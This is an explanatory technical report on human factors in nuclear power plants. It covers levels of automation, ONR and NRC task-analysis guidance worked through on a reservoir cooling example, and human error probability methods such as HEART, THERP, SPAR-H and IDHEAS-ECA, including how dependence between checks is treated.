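Engineers responded partly by describing stages between manual and automatic control. The NRC's human factors guidance uses five levels, which O'Hara and Higgins set out. The right-hand column applies them to the made-up cooling example.

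| Level | Switching to a new water source |
|---|---|
| Manual operation | The operator chooses the source and opens the valves |
| Shared operation | The machine holds the tank level; the operator chooses and connects the source |
| Operation by consent | The machine proposes a source and waits for approval |
| Operation by exception | The machine switches by itself, but asks before a critical step such as pumping in seawater |
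| Autonomous operation | The machine does everything; the operator monitors and acts as backup where possible |

The levels make a design easier to describe, but designers need other evidence to choose among them. The most useful evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, the larger covering 18 studies. People generally performed better with more automation when it worked, but those who had relied on more of it did worse when it failed, and past some point the loss became serious. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that low and intermediate levels make failures easier to detect and manage.

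Automated help can both improve people's performance and mislead them. Manzey and colleagues (2008) had students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those with automated help managed faults better than those without, but they also followed wrong advice in about half of the cases where they could have.

### Automation that changes level

*Adaptive automation* changes level during operation, for example by taking over tasks when an operator is overloaded and returning them when the workload drops. In principle this addresses Bainbridge's complaint, because operators keep some practice.

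In one flight-simulator study, Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) periodically returned engine monitoring to people who normally left it to the machine. Their detection of automation failures afterwards improved by about 66 per cent. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage failures. They found that adaptive automation generally improved performance on ordinary tasks, with mixed effects on workload and awareness, and that changes in the level of automation could themselves distract people. Most participants were students using simplified simulators, so the findings only weakly support claims about trained control room crews.

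There are few examples in nuclear plants. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has a system for normal operations that operators can set to manual, semi-automatic or automatic. It returns to manual if it detects an abnormal condition, such as an emergency shutdown. This may be a sensible design, because separate safety systems protect the reactor at that point, but the operators still get routine control back at a difficult moment.

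### The American update

The NRC's current review guidance dates from 2012 but still relies mainly on the 1983 research. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) is part of an effort to modernise the guidance. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from June, gave early results from a literature review. In December, Dickerson and colleagues at the NRC published a fuller version, which has not been peer-reviewed.

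Dickerson and colleagues narrowed 8,729 search results to 123 sources. About 39 per cent used purely qualitative methods and 24 per cent quantitative ones, with no significant shift towards quantitative methods over time. Most of the sources recommended moderate automation. Dickerson and colleagues report that the 111 sources that discussed how to keep people involved favoured changing the allocation of work during operation over fixing it in advance. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because O'Hara and Higgins found that little of the research involved professional operators or real plants.

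The review identifies a real gap in older methods, which divide work only between people and machines. A new reactor may also rely on gravity, natural circulation and the physics of its fuel. In October 2024 the NRC proposed a rule that would require applicants to show how people, machines and these physical processes share the safety functions. Dickerson and colleagues suggest considering all three together and tracing how a mistake in design or maintenance could spread between them, but they have not yet produced a method for doing so.

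### AI inside the plant

The usual advice in the sources that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed is to let machines gather information and do routine work while people make the decisions, especially when the risk is high. The reason given is that machines lack the necessary judgement. Most of these sources predate today's AI systems, so they are poor evidence of what those systems can do. Their findings about people losing skill and attention are probably less out of date.

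Regulators have been cautious about AI but have not ruled it out. In September 2024, ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They propose judging an AI system by its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and they expect developers to build on established safety engineering. An AI that drafts maintenance schedules for a person to check would therefore face much less scrutiny than one that chooses a reactor's cooling supply. The document sets out principles and does not approve any particular use.

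In a work order for outside research, *Provision of Human Factors Guidance in the Area of Substantiation for Advanced Human Machine Interfaces*, ONR also says it needs to better understand how screen-based controls, digital procedures and high levels of automation affect operators in new reactors.

### What a designer can show on paper

A designer can establish a good deal before building a control room. Calculations can show how long the tank will last and whether a valve can hold its level. Drawings can show whether the plant has the instruments that a decision requires, and a timeline can show whether two urgent tasks fall to the same person. These checks are often sufficient to reject an allocation without a trial, for example when an operator would need to know about a leak that no instrument can detect.

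Accepting an allocation is harder, because designers cannot establish on paper that an operator will notice the new meter slowly rising after ten quiet hours, or will choose well when the machine suddenly hands over control. Both depend on how people behave in the finished job, but the designer has to allocate the work before that job exists.

Dickerson and colleagues recommend testing allocations of work early on simplified simulators, which are cheap enough for trying many arrangements. Many non-experts can take part because the tasks require only practised skills and rule-following. Such trials are therefore useful for comparing displays or workloads, but they leave out the diagnosis of unfamiliar faults, the part of the job that worried Bainbridge most.

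## Task analysis as evidence that an action can be done

Once a designer has given a job to a person, the licensee has to show that the person can do it. The main method is *task analysis*, in which an analyst breaks the job into steps and works out what each step demands, how long it takes and how it could go wrong. Under EHF.5, ONR expects licensees to analyse every task important to safety, and to put more effort into tasks that are difficult or unfamiliar, or whose failure would have severe consequences.

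### Finding the actions

The licensee first needs a complete list of the human actions that can affect safety. EHF.3 calls for a systematic search for these actions across every permitted operating mode and every fault and accident in the safety case. The search includes the work of technicians who test and calibrate equipment, and the decisions of managers and directors who do not work on the plant directly. EHF.4 calls for a similar search for administrative controls, the actions staff take to keep the plant within its operating rules.

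Analysts identify many of the actions from the fault analysis, which shows where the safety argument relies on a person, and others from past events and simulator records. Practitioners cited in the Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), which covers refineries and offshore platforms as well as power stations, recommend working from both possible accidents and written procedures, because any single source misses some tasks. They find maintenance and testing easy to overlook, often because these tasks have no written procedure.

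The analyst has to define each task at a useful level of detail. "Open valve" is too narrow because it leaves out finding the right valve and checking the tank first, while "draining operation" is too broad because draining different tanks may involve different steps.

### Why the numbers come second

Many safety cases need a probability that the operator will fail. ONR wants the licensee to first show through qualitative analysis that the action is feasible and reliable, then base the probability calculation on that analysis.

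An analyst who gives "open the valve" a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure assumes that the operator can reach the valve, recognise it and turn it. If the valve is behind a locked gate and nobody has the key, failure is almost certain, and refining the calculation will not reveal the problem. The written task analysis can also help identify improvements, such as a clearer label.

ONR accepts that some safety cases need no human error probabilities. The Energy Institute is more sceptical of these probabilities. It warns that they can take a lot of effort, deal poorly with deliberate rule-breaking and often carry very large uncertainties. It counts extensive calculation without a solid qualitative analysis as a sign of poor work.

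### A worked example

One Energy Institute case study comes from the design of a nuclear power station, where the safety report had identified more than 50 safety-critical operator actions. The example below concerns one of these actions.

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat. If the main water supply for removing that heat fails, a backup supply starts automatically and draws on storage tanks. Condensers normally turn the steam back into water and return it to the tanks. If the condensers are unavailable, the tanks slowly empty. If a separate heat removal system is also unavailable, operators must bring in water from the town's reservoir by opening valves there and at the plant.

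The analyst begins by specifying the claim. For administrative controls, ONR suggests asking what the person must achieve, who does it, when, where and how, and the same questions suit this action:

- **What:** restore the water supply before the tanks run dry.
- **Who:** the control room crew and a field operator.
- **When:** after an alarm shows that 45 minutes of water remain.
- **Where:** in the control room, at the reservoir and at the plant valves.
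- **How:** by opening named valves, following a written procedure.

Next, the analyst divides the task into steps. A common method is *hierarchical task analysis*, which splits a goal into smaller tasks and then splits those further where more detail would help. There is no fixed rule for where to stop. The Energy Institute advises describing the safety-critical parts in detail and the rest briefly, because too much detail produces information of little practical use.

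The table shows a simplified result. The water system, the 45-minute alarm and the main failures in steps 1, 5 and 7 come from the case study. The remaining details, including all the step times, are made up.

| Step | Cue | Action | Possible error | Recovery | Minutes (running total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm shows 45 minutes of water left | Confirm the tank level | Busy crew misses the alarm | A colleague also monitors the level | 2 (2) |
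| 2 | Low level confirmed | Check the other cooling options and choose the reservoir | Crew waits, hoping to restore the condensers | Procedure sets a deadline for deciding | 5 (7) |
| 3 | Decision made | Send a field operator and name the valves | Operator mishears a valve number | Operator repeats the instruction back | 3 (10) |
| 4 | Instruction received | Drive to the reservoir | Operator takes a wrong turning | Control room gives directions by radio | 12 (22) |
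| 5 | Labels on the valves | Find and open the reservoir valves | Operator opens the wrong valve | Control room display shows actual valve positions | 8 (30) |
| 6 | Field operator reports success | Open the plant valves | Crew leaves one closed | Crew checks the display in step 7 | 5 (35) |
| 7 | Crew reports all valves open | Check every valve position | Crew skips the check | Supervisor asks for the readings | 3 (38) |

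The crew finishes at minute 38, seven minutes before the water runs out. This happens hours after the reactor shuts down, so the thirty-minute rule does not add a compulsory wait.

To find possible errors, the analyst can use a list of prompts, such as whether someone might leave out an action, do it too late, do the right thing to the wrong object or misread the information. Applying every prompt to every step would take too long, so analysts usually choose the most relevant ones. The Energy Institute recommends including less experienced staff in group sessions, because experienced staff may take established habits for granted. ONR expects the search to go beyond obvious errors, since UK courts have made clear that employers' duties under the 1974 Act are not limited to obvious risks.

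A recovery is useful only if there is time for it. Suppose the check in step 7 reveals a closed reservoir valve at minute 38. The field operator then has seven minutes to correct it, but finding and opening the valves took eight minutes the first time. The operator might succeed in time, since only one valve needs opening, but the safety case could not rely on that. If a second person opened the plant valves during the drive, the check would finish at minute 33, leaving twelve minutes for a correction.

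The analyst also looks for *performance shaping factors*, the conditions that make errors more or less likely. They include lighting, training, fatigue and the design of displays. At this stage the purpose is to find conditions that the licensee can improve. The case study identified three:

- The crew would have to monitor the tank level for several hours while doing other work. The analysts recommended the 45-minute alarm, which the original design lacked.
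- The field operator might have to find the reservoir valves in darkness or bad weather. The analysts recommended prominent labels and written directions. (In ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2024), valves count as user interfaces and need clear labels, just as control room displays do.)
- The water lines had no flow meters, so the crew had no independent way to check that water was flowing. The analysts recommended displaying each valve's actual position, since a display of the position it had been told to take could mislead the crew.

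These conditions can change during an event. If darkness increases the time at the reservoir from eight minutes to twenty, the last plant valve opens at minute 47, two minutes too late. ONR therefore expects analysts to consider how alarms, instrument failures or spreading smoke might affect people at different stages.

### Recording assumptions and shortfalls

The times in the table assume that a field operator is free and has a vehicle and a working radio. ONR expects the licensee to record such assumptions and later support them with evidence. A safety case written before construction may contain many of them, but the number should fall as the design develops.

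If the evidence does not support the action, the analyst records a shortfall, explains how much risk it leaves and recommends improvements in order of priority. In the example, the licensee might set the alarm to sound earlier or guarantee a second person for the plant valves. If neither is enough, the licensee may have to automate the job. In the case study, the analysts did their work early enough for the station to adopt their recommendations at little cost.

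ONR also considers it good practice to keep an *operator schedule*, a list of every human action the safety case relies on. For the reservoir task, the entry would state which faults require the task, what safety function it supports, what equipment it needs and where to find the evidence. The entry could also identify the relevant procedure, training and staff.

The schedule helps the licensee notice when a seemingly unrelated change affects a safety claim. For example, a manager who wants to sell the only vehicle suitable for the reservoir road could see that an emergency action depends on it.

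### How realistic the evidence is

Analysts can gather evidence in several ways, from discussing drawings to carrying out the task at the plant. This table applies four of them to the reservoir example.

| Method | What the analyst does | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discusses drawings and procedures with designers and operators | The water line has no flow meter | The valves are hard to find in the dark |
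| Mock-up | Has operators try the steps on a physical or virtual model | The valve positions are on a separate screen | The road to the reservoir is often blocked |
| Walkthrough | Goes through the steps at the real location with an operator | A pipe hides one of the labels | The radio is too busy during an emergency |
| Trial | Has staff perform the task under realistic conditions and times them | The steps take longer together than separately | A real emergency is more surprising and stressful |

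ONR wants the most realistic practicable method, especially for actions that are new, complex or very important. High-hazard decommissioning work, for example, may justify a highly realistic trial. Simpler methods still help early in a design, and ONR says in its guide to interfaces that paper mock-ups can be very effective.

The Energy Institute considers it especially valuable to watch an operator go through a task while explaining each step. Observation can reveal problems that staff have stopped noticing. In one of the institute's case studies, analysts watched workers at a chemical plant unload drums of organic peroxide, which can explode. The mix of plastic and metal drums caused confusion that distracted the workers from the safety-critical steps.

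Records of past events are useful too, but ONR is cautious about relying on them alone. People may not report every failure, so a clean record can make a task look more reliable than it is.

### Administrative controls and usable procedures

ONR's *Procedure Design and Administrative Controls* (2022) distinguishes administrative controls from the operating rules they put into practice. For example, an operating rule might require a tank to hold a minimum amount of water, and the administrative control might be an operator checking the level every shift and adding water when necessary.

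Some administrative controls are less visible, such as a permit system that prevents maintenance staff from opening a pipe still in use, or a temporary instruction that replaces an automatic system during repairs. ONR expects licensees to identify these controls even when the safety case relies on them only implicitly. It also warns against claiming very high protection from several supposedly independent controls, since they may fail together.

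People usually carry out these controls by following a written procedure, but they do not always need it in front of them. ONR gives an example with three levels of use. For the most demanding tasks, the worker follows the procedure step by step. For others, the worker keeps it nearby and checks it after each block of steps, or consults it only when needed. In a glovebox, where workers handle radioactive material through sealed gloves, one person can read out each step while another performs it.

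Good procedures put one action in each sentence and state what result to expect. They mark the points where work must stop for a check, and state what the checker must look at. Without that information, a signature may not show that the check was done. ONR also expects the people who will use a procedure to help write and test it, and prefers that procedures for actions after a fault be tested in a simulator.

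Emergency procedures need to be shorter and simpler, because background explanation can get in the way. They should also state clearly when to start using them, because staff can lose valuable time if they are reluctant to accept how bad conditions have become.

Computerised procedures can collect plant data and carry out some steps, but ONR wants operators to remain in control. Operators should choose the procedure, see all the data the computer uses and be able to interrupt it safely at any point. They also need a backup procedure, and the licensee has to show that they can switch to it in time.

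### Shortcuts that ONR questions

Task analysis takes time, and licensees sometimes argue that they do not need it. ONR advises inspectors to be cautious about several of these arguments.

ONR wants evidence that an action is possible even when the licensee has assumed a high chance of human error. Early in a design, analysts use generic probabilities called *screening values* to see which actions contribute most to the risk. An analyst might assume that operators fail once in ten attempts and argue that this is pessimistic enough that the action needs no further study. But operators who cannot perform the action will fail every time. Screening by risk may also miss important actions, because the risk figures depend on untested assumptions about people.

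A rare fault may contribute little to the overall risk, but the argument that an action will rarely be needed is not evidence that operators will cope when it is. ONR wants more analysis of such actions because operators will have little experience of them.

The argument that human error makes no difference to the overall risk is harder to dismiss. The licensee assumes that every operator action fails and shows that the risk still meets ONR's basic safety objective. If the calculation is complete, the plant does not need those actions to meet the objective.

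ONR mainly objects that the licensee would need to have identified every important error and every way errors could combine. Assuming that an action fails also covers only a crew that does not carry it out. A crew that misunderstands the fault might switch off working equipment, and the analyst has to model that separately.

ONR also objects that the argument sidesteps the ALARP test and could encourage people to accept avoidable errors. The regulatory focus levels in ONR's 2026 draft might weaken this objection in practice, but the problem of errors the analyst has missed would remain.

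Some licensees avoid detailed task analysis by using *time response curves*, which estimate the chance of success from the time available. ONR says such curves have been invalidated in at least two cases, and prefers other methods or independent support for the results.

### Work as described and work as done

A task analysis may describe how people are supposed to work rather than how they do. At an existing plant, ONR expects the analysis to reflect the real work, including any differences from the drawings and procedures. Staff may be reluctant to admit that they skip steps, so the Energy Institute recommends assuring them that they will face no repercussions and asking how the system could fail them. But even an honest worker may take more care than usual while an analyst is watching.

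At a new plant there is no real work to observe yet, so analysts have to rely on similar plants and experienced operators.

Task analysis also works better for a known sequence of actions than for an uncertain diagnosis. The Energy Institute notes that people responding to an accident often do not follow a fixed series of steps. Analysts can list the decisions involved, but putting them in a table may make the response look more orderly than it would be.

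In the reservoir example, the five minutes for deciding to use the reservoir are therefore the least certain time. An analyst can time the drive by making it several times, including at night, but cannot learn from a walkthrough how long a crew would keep trying to restore the condensers in a real emergency.

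## Calculating the probability of a single human error

Nobody can measure in advance how long a crew would keep trying to restore the condensers, but the plant's probabilistic safety analysis still needs a *human error probability* (HEP) for the reservoir task. An HEP is the number of failures divided by the number of times people have to do the task, so an HEP of 0.01 means one failure in a hundred attempts on average. Crews may never have done the reservoir task in a real emergency, so the analyst has no failures to count and must estimate the HEP from published tables, data on similar tasks and judgement.

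### From an error probability to a plant risk

Analysts use HEPs in a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough, the analyst adds their probabilities (a close approximation when they are small). If several independent failures must happen together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose the main cooling pump stops once every ten years. The backup pump has a 0.005 probability of failing to start, and the operator has a 0.02 probability of failing to start it. Either failure would leave the plant without cooling, so the probability of losing cooling after each stoppage is about 0.025. The plant then loses cooling about once in 400 years, before counting any other barrier. If the analyst had put the operator's HEP at 0.002 instead of 0.02, the answer would have been about once in 1,400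 years. These numbers are made up, but they show how much a single estimate of human error can affect the result.

Type A errors, which people make before the fault, and Type B errors, which start it, go into the same tree. ONR expects significant maintenance and calibration errors to have their own probabilities unless the equipment's failure rates already include them.

### What EHF.10 asks of the number

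EHF.10, the principle on human reliability analysis, does not prescribe a method. Under ONR's guide, the human error probability (HEP) should be based on task analysis, the calculation should be transparent and correct, and a second analyst should arrive at a similar result.

ONR also wants the licensee to explain the assumptions behind the number. If the number comes from a database, the data should describe people who worked in similar conditions. If the analyst has assumed better labels on the reservoir valves, the safety case should say so and show how reliability would fall without them. An HEP below 1 in 100,000 may lead an inspector to ask whether the licensee should rely on a person at all.

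### HEART and NARA

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is a quick method that British nuclear analysts have used extensively. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) traces it to a 1985 paper by J. C. Williams of the Central Electricity Generating Board.

The analyst first chooses one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP for good conditions. The analyst then picks the relevant *error-producing conditions* from a list of 38. Each has a multiplier, which is the most that the condition could raise the HEP. Finally, the analyst judges what proportion of that full effect applies, from 0 to 1:

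HEP = nominal value × the product of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] for every condition

A proportion of 0 leaves the HEP unchanged, and a proportion of 1 applies the whole multiplier.

The reservoir task fits the type in which someone shifts a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking. Its nominal HEP is 0.003. The crew is short of time, a condition with a multiplier of 11, and has little experience of the task, which has a multiplier of 3. Suppose the analyst judges both proportions to be 0.4:

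- Time shortage: (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5
- Inexperience: (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8
- HEP = 0.003 × 5 × 1.8 = 0.027

The crew would fail about once in 37 attempts. The next table changes only the proportion for time shortage.

| Judged proportion | Factor for time shortage | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.059 |

The task analysis showed that the crew would finish seven minutes before the water ran out, but HEART has no rule for turning seven minutes into a proportion. An analyst who chose 0.1 for both conditions would get 0.007, and one who chose 0.8 for both would get 0.070, ten times as much. This makes ONR's test of repeatability hard to pass. Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors could calculate very different HEPs for the same task, partly because the descriptions of task types and conditions are not clear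 enough. An analyst can also count a problem twice if the task type already accounts for it.

HEART is more dependable for comparing improvements. Having a second person open the plant valves would remove the time shortage and reduce the HEP from 0.027 to 0.005. Training that removed the inexperience would reduce it only to 0.015. If the inexperience judgement stays the same, adding the second person remains the better choice for any time-shortage proportion above 0.08.

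The human factors specialist Barry Kirwan developed Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), a later version of HEART. It keeps HEART's formula but has task types suited to nuclear plants. These should make it easier to choose a starting value, but the analyst still has to judge the proportions.

### THERP and SPAR-H

An older American method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), divides a task much more finely. Alan Swain developed it at Sandia National Laboratories, and he and H. E. Guttmann published its handbook in 1983. The analyst looks up an HEP for each small element of the task, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, adjusts for working conditions and for dependence between the elements, and combines the results in a tree of possible failures. Ten independent elements with an HEP of 0.003 each give a total of about 0.03.

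THERP leaves an audit trail, but it is time-consuming and can involve a team of specialists. Bell and Holroyd report the common criticism that methods of its generation neglect the wider context and *errors of commission*, in which someone does the wrong thing instead of omitting the right one.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC uses, starts with just two values, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and available time. Bad conditions can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. A diagnosis with a combined factor of 200 would have an HEP of 2. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

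HEP = (base × factor) ÷ [base × (factor − 1) + 1]

Here the corrected value is 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67. In HEART, the analyst simply stops at 1.

### IDHEAS-ECA and the chance of running out of time

NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) gives a more recent method. The analyst considers five ways to fail at a task: in detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the action, or coordinating between teams. The analyst sets a base HEP for each from how familiar the scenario is, how good the information is, and how complex the task is. Another 17 factors, such as staffing and noise, can raise it.

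HEART multiplies these effects, whereas IDHEAS-ECA adds them. Five conditions that would each double the HEP alone would together raise it by a factor of 32 in HEART and 6 in IDHEAS-ECA. The two methods can therefore give very different HEPs for a task with many such conditions, even if the analysts agree about every condition.

IDHEAS-ECA also separates mistakes from slowness:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

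Pc is the chance that the crew makes an error that causes the action to fail, even though there is enough time. Pt is the chance that a crew working at a normal pace, without complications, needs more time than is available. Errors caused by feeling rushed count toward Pc.

Suppose the time required follows a normal distribution with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and the operators have exactly 30 minutes. That is two standard deviations above the mean, so Pt is about 0.023. If Pc is 0.01, the overall HEP is about 0.033, and running out of time contributes more to it than mistakes do.

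That answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, because most crews finish at around the same time but a few take much longer. With the same mean and standard deviation, a lognormal distribution raises Pt to about 0.038. The time available is also uncertain, and NRC warns that using a single value for it makes Pt too low. If both times were normally distributed, and the time available had a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5 minutes, Pt would rise from the original 0.023 to 0.079.

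Analysts rarely have enough timings to establish these distributions. The NRC suggests asking operators how long the fastest and slowest crews would take, then judging what share of crews would finish by each time. The inputs to the precise formula for Pt may therefore be informed guesses.

### Time-reliability curves

Some licensees use time response curves, also called *time-reliability curves*, in place of detailed task analysis. The analyst calculates how long the crew has to act and reads the human error probability (HEP) off the curve.

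The HEP falls as the available time increases, so almost any action can look reliable if enough time is available. But extra time corrects a wrong diagnosis only if something makes the crew reconsider, such as a new alarm or a new shift. ONR tells inspectors to check that analysts who credit extra time have identified what would prompt the recovery. The need for a prompt is probably a better reason for caution than ONR's mention of invalidated curves, because ONR does not identify the cases. IDHEAS-ECA largely avoids this problem, because extra time reduces Pt but does not automatically reduce Pc.

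### Computer screens

Most of these methods predate control rooms in which operators work mainly through screens. ONR commissioned the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash to study the problem. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (research report RRR-048, 2020) covers research on interface design, on methods for estimating human error, and on error rates in nuclear plants, aviation and ordinary computer use. The search for this research was quick and was not meant to be exhaustive.

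The consultants pooled 67 error probabilities, of which 46 were new and 21 came from a 2010 review for ONR's predecessor. Fifty-three of the 67 came from the nuclear industry. For each theme, the table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles and the geometric mean, a type of average suited to numbers that differ by factors of ten.

| Theme | Geometric mean | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks, including diagnosis | 0.07 | 0.003–0.9 |
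| Limited time | 0.09 | 0.02–0.5 |
| Teamwork and communication | 0.005 | 0.002–0.01 |
| Procedures | 0.01 | 0.003–0.1 |
| Moving between screens | 0.02 | 0.008–0.05 |
| Reading data | 0.01 | 0.002–0.05 |
| Operating controls | 0.01 | 0.004–0.04 |
| All data | 0.02 | 0.002–0.4 |

The themes overlap, and some of the data come from tasks very different from reactor control. The figures for operating controls include an experiment with an on-screen keyboard that appeared in random positions. The most reliable team in the data worked remotely and had hours or days to correct its mistakes. Many of the figures for limited time came from students. In one of these experiments, error rates were still about 0.1 when people had 60 per cent more time than the standard for the task.

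Frazer Nash concluded that there was no general case for claiming an HEP below 0.001 when a task involves a computer interface. A licensee could claim a lower HEP if it had data from its own system. For tasks that require diagnosis or decisions, the consultants suggested an HEP between 0.1 and 1, or as low as 0.01 if practical trials had shown that the design supports the operator's thinking. The 0.001 limit may partly reflect the size of the experiments, since it takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 0.001.

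The consultants relied mainly on qualitative evidence about the design because they found no sound way to derive a human error probability (HEP) from a screen's features. Studies classified errors differently and rarely described the tasks or interfaces well enough for an analyst to match them to a new plant. The 2010 review had found that THERP and SPAR-H gave HEPs about a tenth of those in published data on computer interfaces. HEART might suit complex tasks better, but analysts would still have little data to support their judgements. The consultants could not tell whether NARA was suitable.

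Designers can find and remove an error without knowing its probability. In one method, they map every state of the interface and each action that moves it to another state, then work out what would happen if the operator chose the wrong action. Developers of medical devices use such methods, but Frazer Nash found little sign of them in nuclear design. The work is demanding, especially for a control room, which has far more states than the simple devices, such as calculators and ticket machines, that most published examples cover.

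The consultants also relied on a 2017 experiment from Norway's Halden research project, in which 16 licensed operators answered questions about a plant using analogue and digital displays. The type of task affected errors more than the type of display, although people were about 20 per cent slower with the digital displays. Frazer Nash took this as clear evidence that errors come from the task when the interface is good. That seems too strong a conclusion from a small experiment that did not require people to move between screens or operate controls. The consultants also cautioned that Halden had designed interfaces for decades and that a less experienced team might not match its quality.

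By 2020, South Korean researchers were collecting better data from experienced operators in simulators with screen-based controls. Their preliminary results included 22 error probabilities, but apparently none for errors in finding the right screen.

### Where the base numbers come from

Methods borrow from one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. SPAR-H's two base values were calibrated against other methods, and its conditions were adapted from sources including THERP and HEART. If SPAR-H and THERP give similar answers, they may share a mistake.

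IDHEAS-ECA bases many of its adjustments on firmer evidence, from studies and operating records that compare error rates under different conditions. But its lowest HEPs rest on an assumption about the best a well-supervised crew can achieve. NRC also warns that the underlying data come from people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it. An analyst who gives extra credit for ordinary checking may therefore count it twice.

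Some direct evidence supports the older methods. Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 test in which 30 practitioners used HEART, THERP or a third method to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew. All three methods were reasonably accurate, though analysts could have applied them more consistently. The result supports using HEPs to separate tasks that people often get wrong from those they rarely get wrong, but it gives little reason to trust a difference as small as that between 0.02 and 0.03.

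For tasks on computer screens, Frazer Nash suggests running the probabilistic analysis with a central human error probability of 0.02, a lower value of 0.002 and an upper value of 1. If the operator in the earlier example starts the backup pump from a screen, the plant would lose cooling about once in 400 years with the central value, once in 1,400 years with the lower value and once in ten years with the upper value. Because this range is so wide, the designer would learn more by asking whether the pump could start automatically than by refining the estimate.

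## Dependence between actions and limits on claimed reliability

A safety case often relies on several human actions in the same accident. Suppose a technician services the backup pump and may leave its valve closed. The technician checks the valve afterwards, a colleague checks it again an hour later, and a supervisor standing beside the colleague confirms the reading. If each person misses a closed valve once in a hundred times, multiplying the three probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that all three miss it.

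That answer is right only if the checks are independent, and these are not. The colleague has seen the technician's signature and expects to find the valve open. The supervisor reads the same label as the colleague. If the label is on the wrong valve, all three people can look carefully and still miss the closed one. *Dependence* is how much failure at one action raises the chance of failure at a later one, and analysts have to allow for it before they multiply the probabilities.

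### How failures come together

In its guide on human reliability, ONR distinguishes direct from indirect dependence. In *direct dependence*, one error makes a later error in the same fault sequence more likely. The same person may make both errors, or one person's error may contribute to another's, as when the technician's signature reassures the colleague.

An early failure can also use up the time needed for a later action. In the reservoir task, the crew finished seven minutes before the water ran out. If it had spent ten more minutes trying to restore the condensers, it would have finished three minutes too late, even if everyone had worked perfectly after that.

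ONR wants licensees to look for direct dependence between Type A, B and C actions in the same sequence, and between several Type C actions. It also wants them to consider dependence between maintenance work and the test that returns the equipment to service. A technician who misunderstands how a valve works may carry the same misunderstanding into the test, which licensees often cite as the way they would discover a maintenance error.

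In *indirect dependence*, shared conditions such as a heavy workload or a poor safety culture make all the errors more likely, without one error causing another. Suppose 2 per cent of shifts are badly overloaded. On those shifts each checker misses half of all closed valves, and on other shifts nobody misses any. Each checker's average failure rate is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, as before. If all three check a closed valve on the same shift, the probability that they all miss it is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one in 400. An analyst who knew only the average rates would still multiply them and get one in a million.

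People can also depend too heavily on machines. ONR calls this *human–system dependence* and treats it as part of the analysis of direct dependence. For example, an operator may have to stop filling a tank at a marked level, with an automatic cut-off set slightly higher. After years of the cut-off always working, the operator may start the pump and go to do something else. The safety case still includes two barriers, but if the cut-off fails, nobody will be watching the level.

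### THERP's conditional probabilities

Analysts usually quantify direct dependence with rules from THERP, the American handbook method. The rules convert P, the probability that someone fails at an action considered alone, into the *conditional probability* that they fail at it when the previous action has already failed.

| Level of dependence | Formula | If P = 0.01 | If P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
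| Zero | P | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19P) ÷ 20 | 0.060 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) ÷ 7 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + P) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for low dependence is equivalent to assuming that the first failure guarantees the second failure in one case out of twenty and has no effect on it in the other nineteen. For moderate dependence the fraction is one in seven, and for high dependence it is one in two.

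In the valve example, the analyst might judge the colleague's check to be moderately dependent on the technician's, and the supervisor's to be highly dependent on the colleague's. The probability that all three fail is then:

0.01 × 0.151 × 0.505 = 0.00076

That is about once in 1,300 times, or roughly 760 times as often as the independent calculation suggested.

The last two columns of the table also show why a more careful checker may add very little. If the supervisor became ten times as reliable, the combined probability would stay at about 0.00076, because most of the remaining risk comes from the supervisor repeating the colleague's mistake. If the supervisor instead made a separate check with only low dependence on the colleague's, the combined probability would fall to 0.00009. Confirming that water flows through the valve might be such a check, since it does not rely on the label.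 ONR suggests similar changes, such as using different instruments or giving some steps to different people.

The formulas rest on little evidence. A 2010 report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events*, called the basis of the THERP rules obscure and noted that they were written for successive tasks in one process. Analysts now apply them to whole accidents.

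EPRI also objected that analysts use the same conditional probabilities whatever caused the first failure. A crew that misunderstands an accident may keep making the wrong decision until something corrects it, whereas one that understands the accident but turns the wrong switch has much less reason to fail at the next task.

### Choosing the level

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) lists signs of dependence between actions. Analysts should ask whether the same people perform the actions, whether the actions are close enough in time for a mistaken belief to persist, and whether they rely on the same cues and procedures. They should also consider whether the actions are similar, whether they happen in the same place or under similar working conditions, and whether the crew's reason for one decision could influence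 another.

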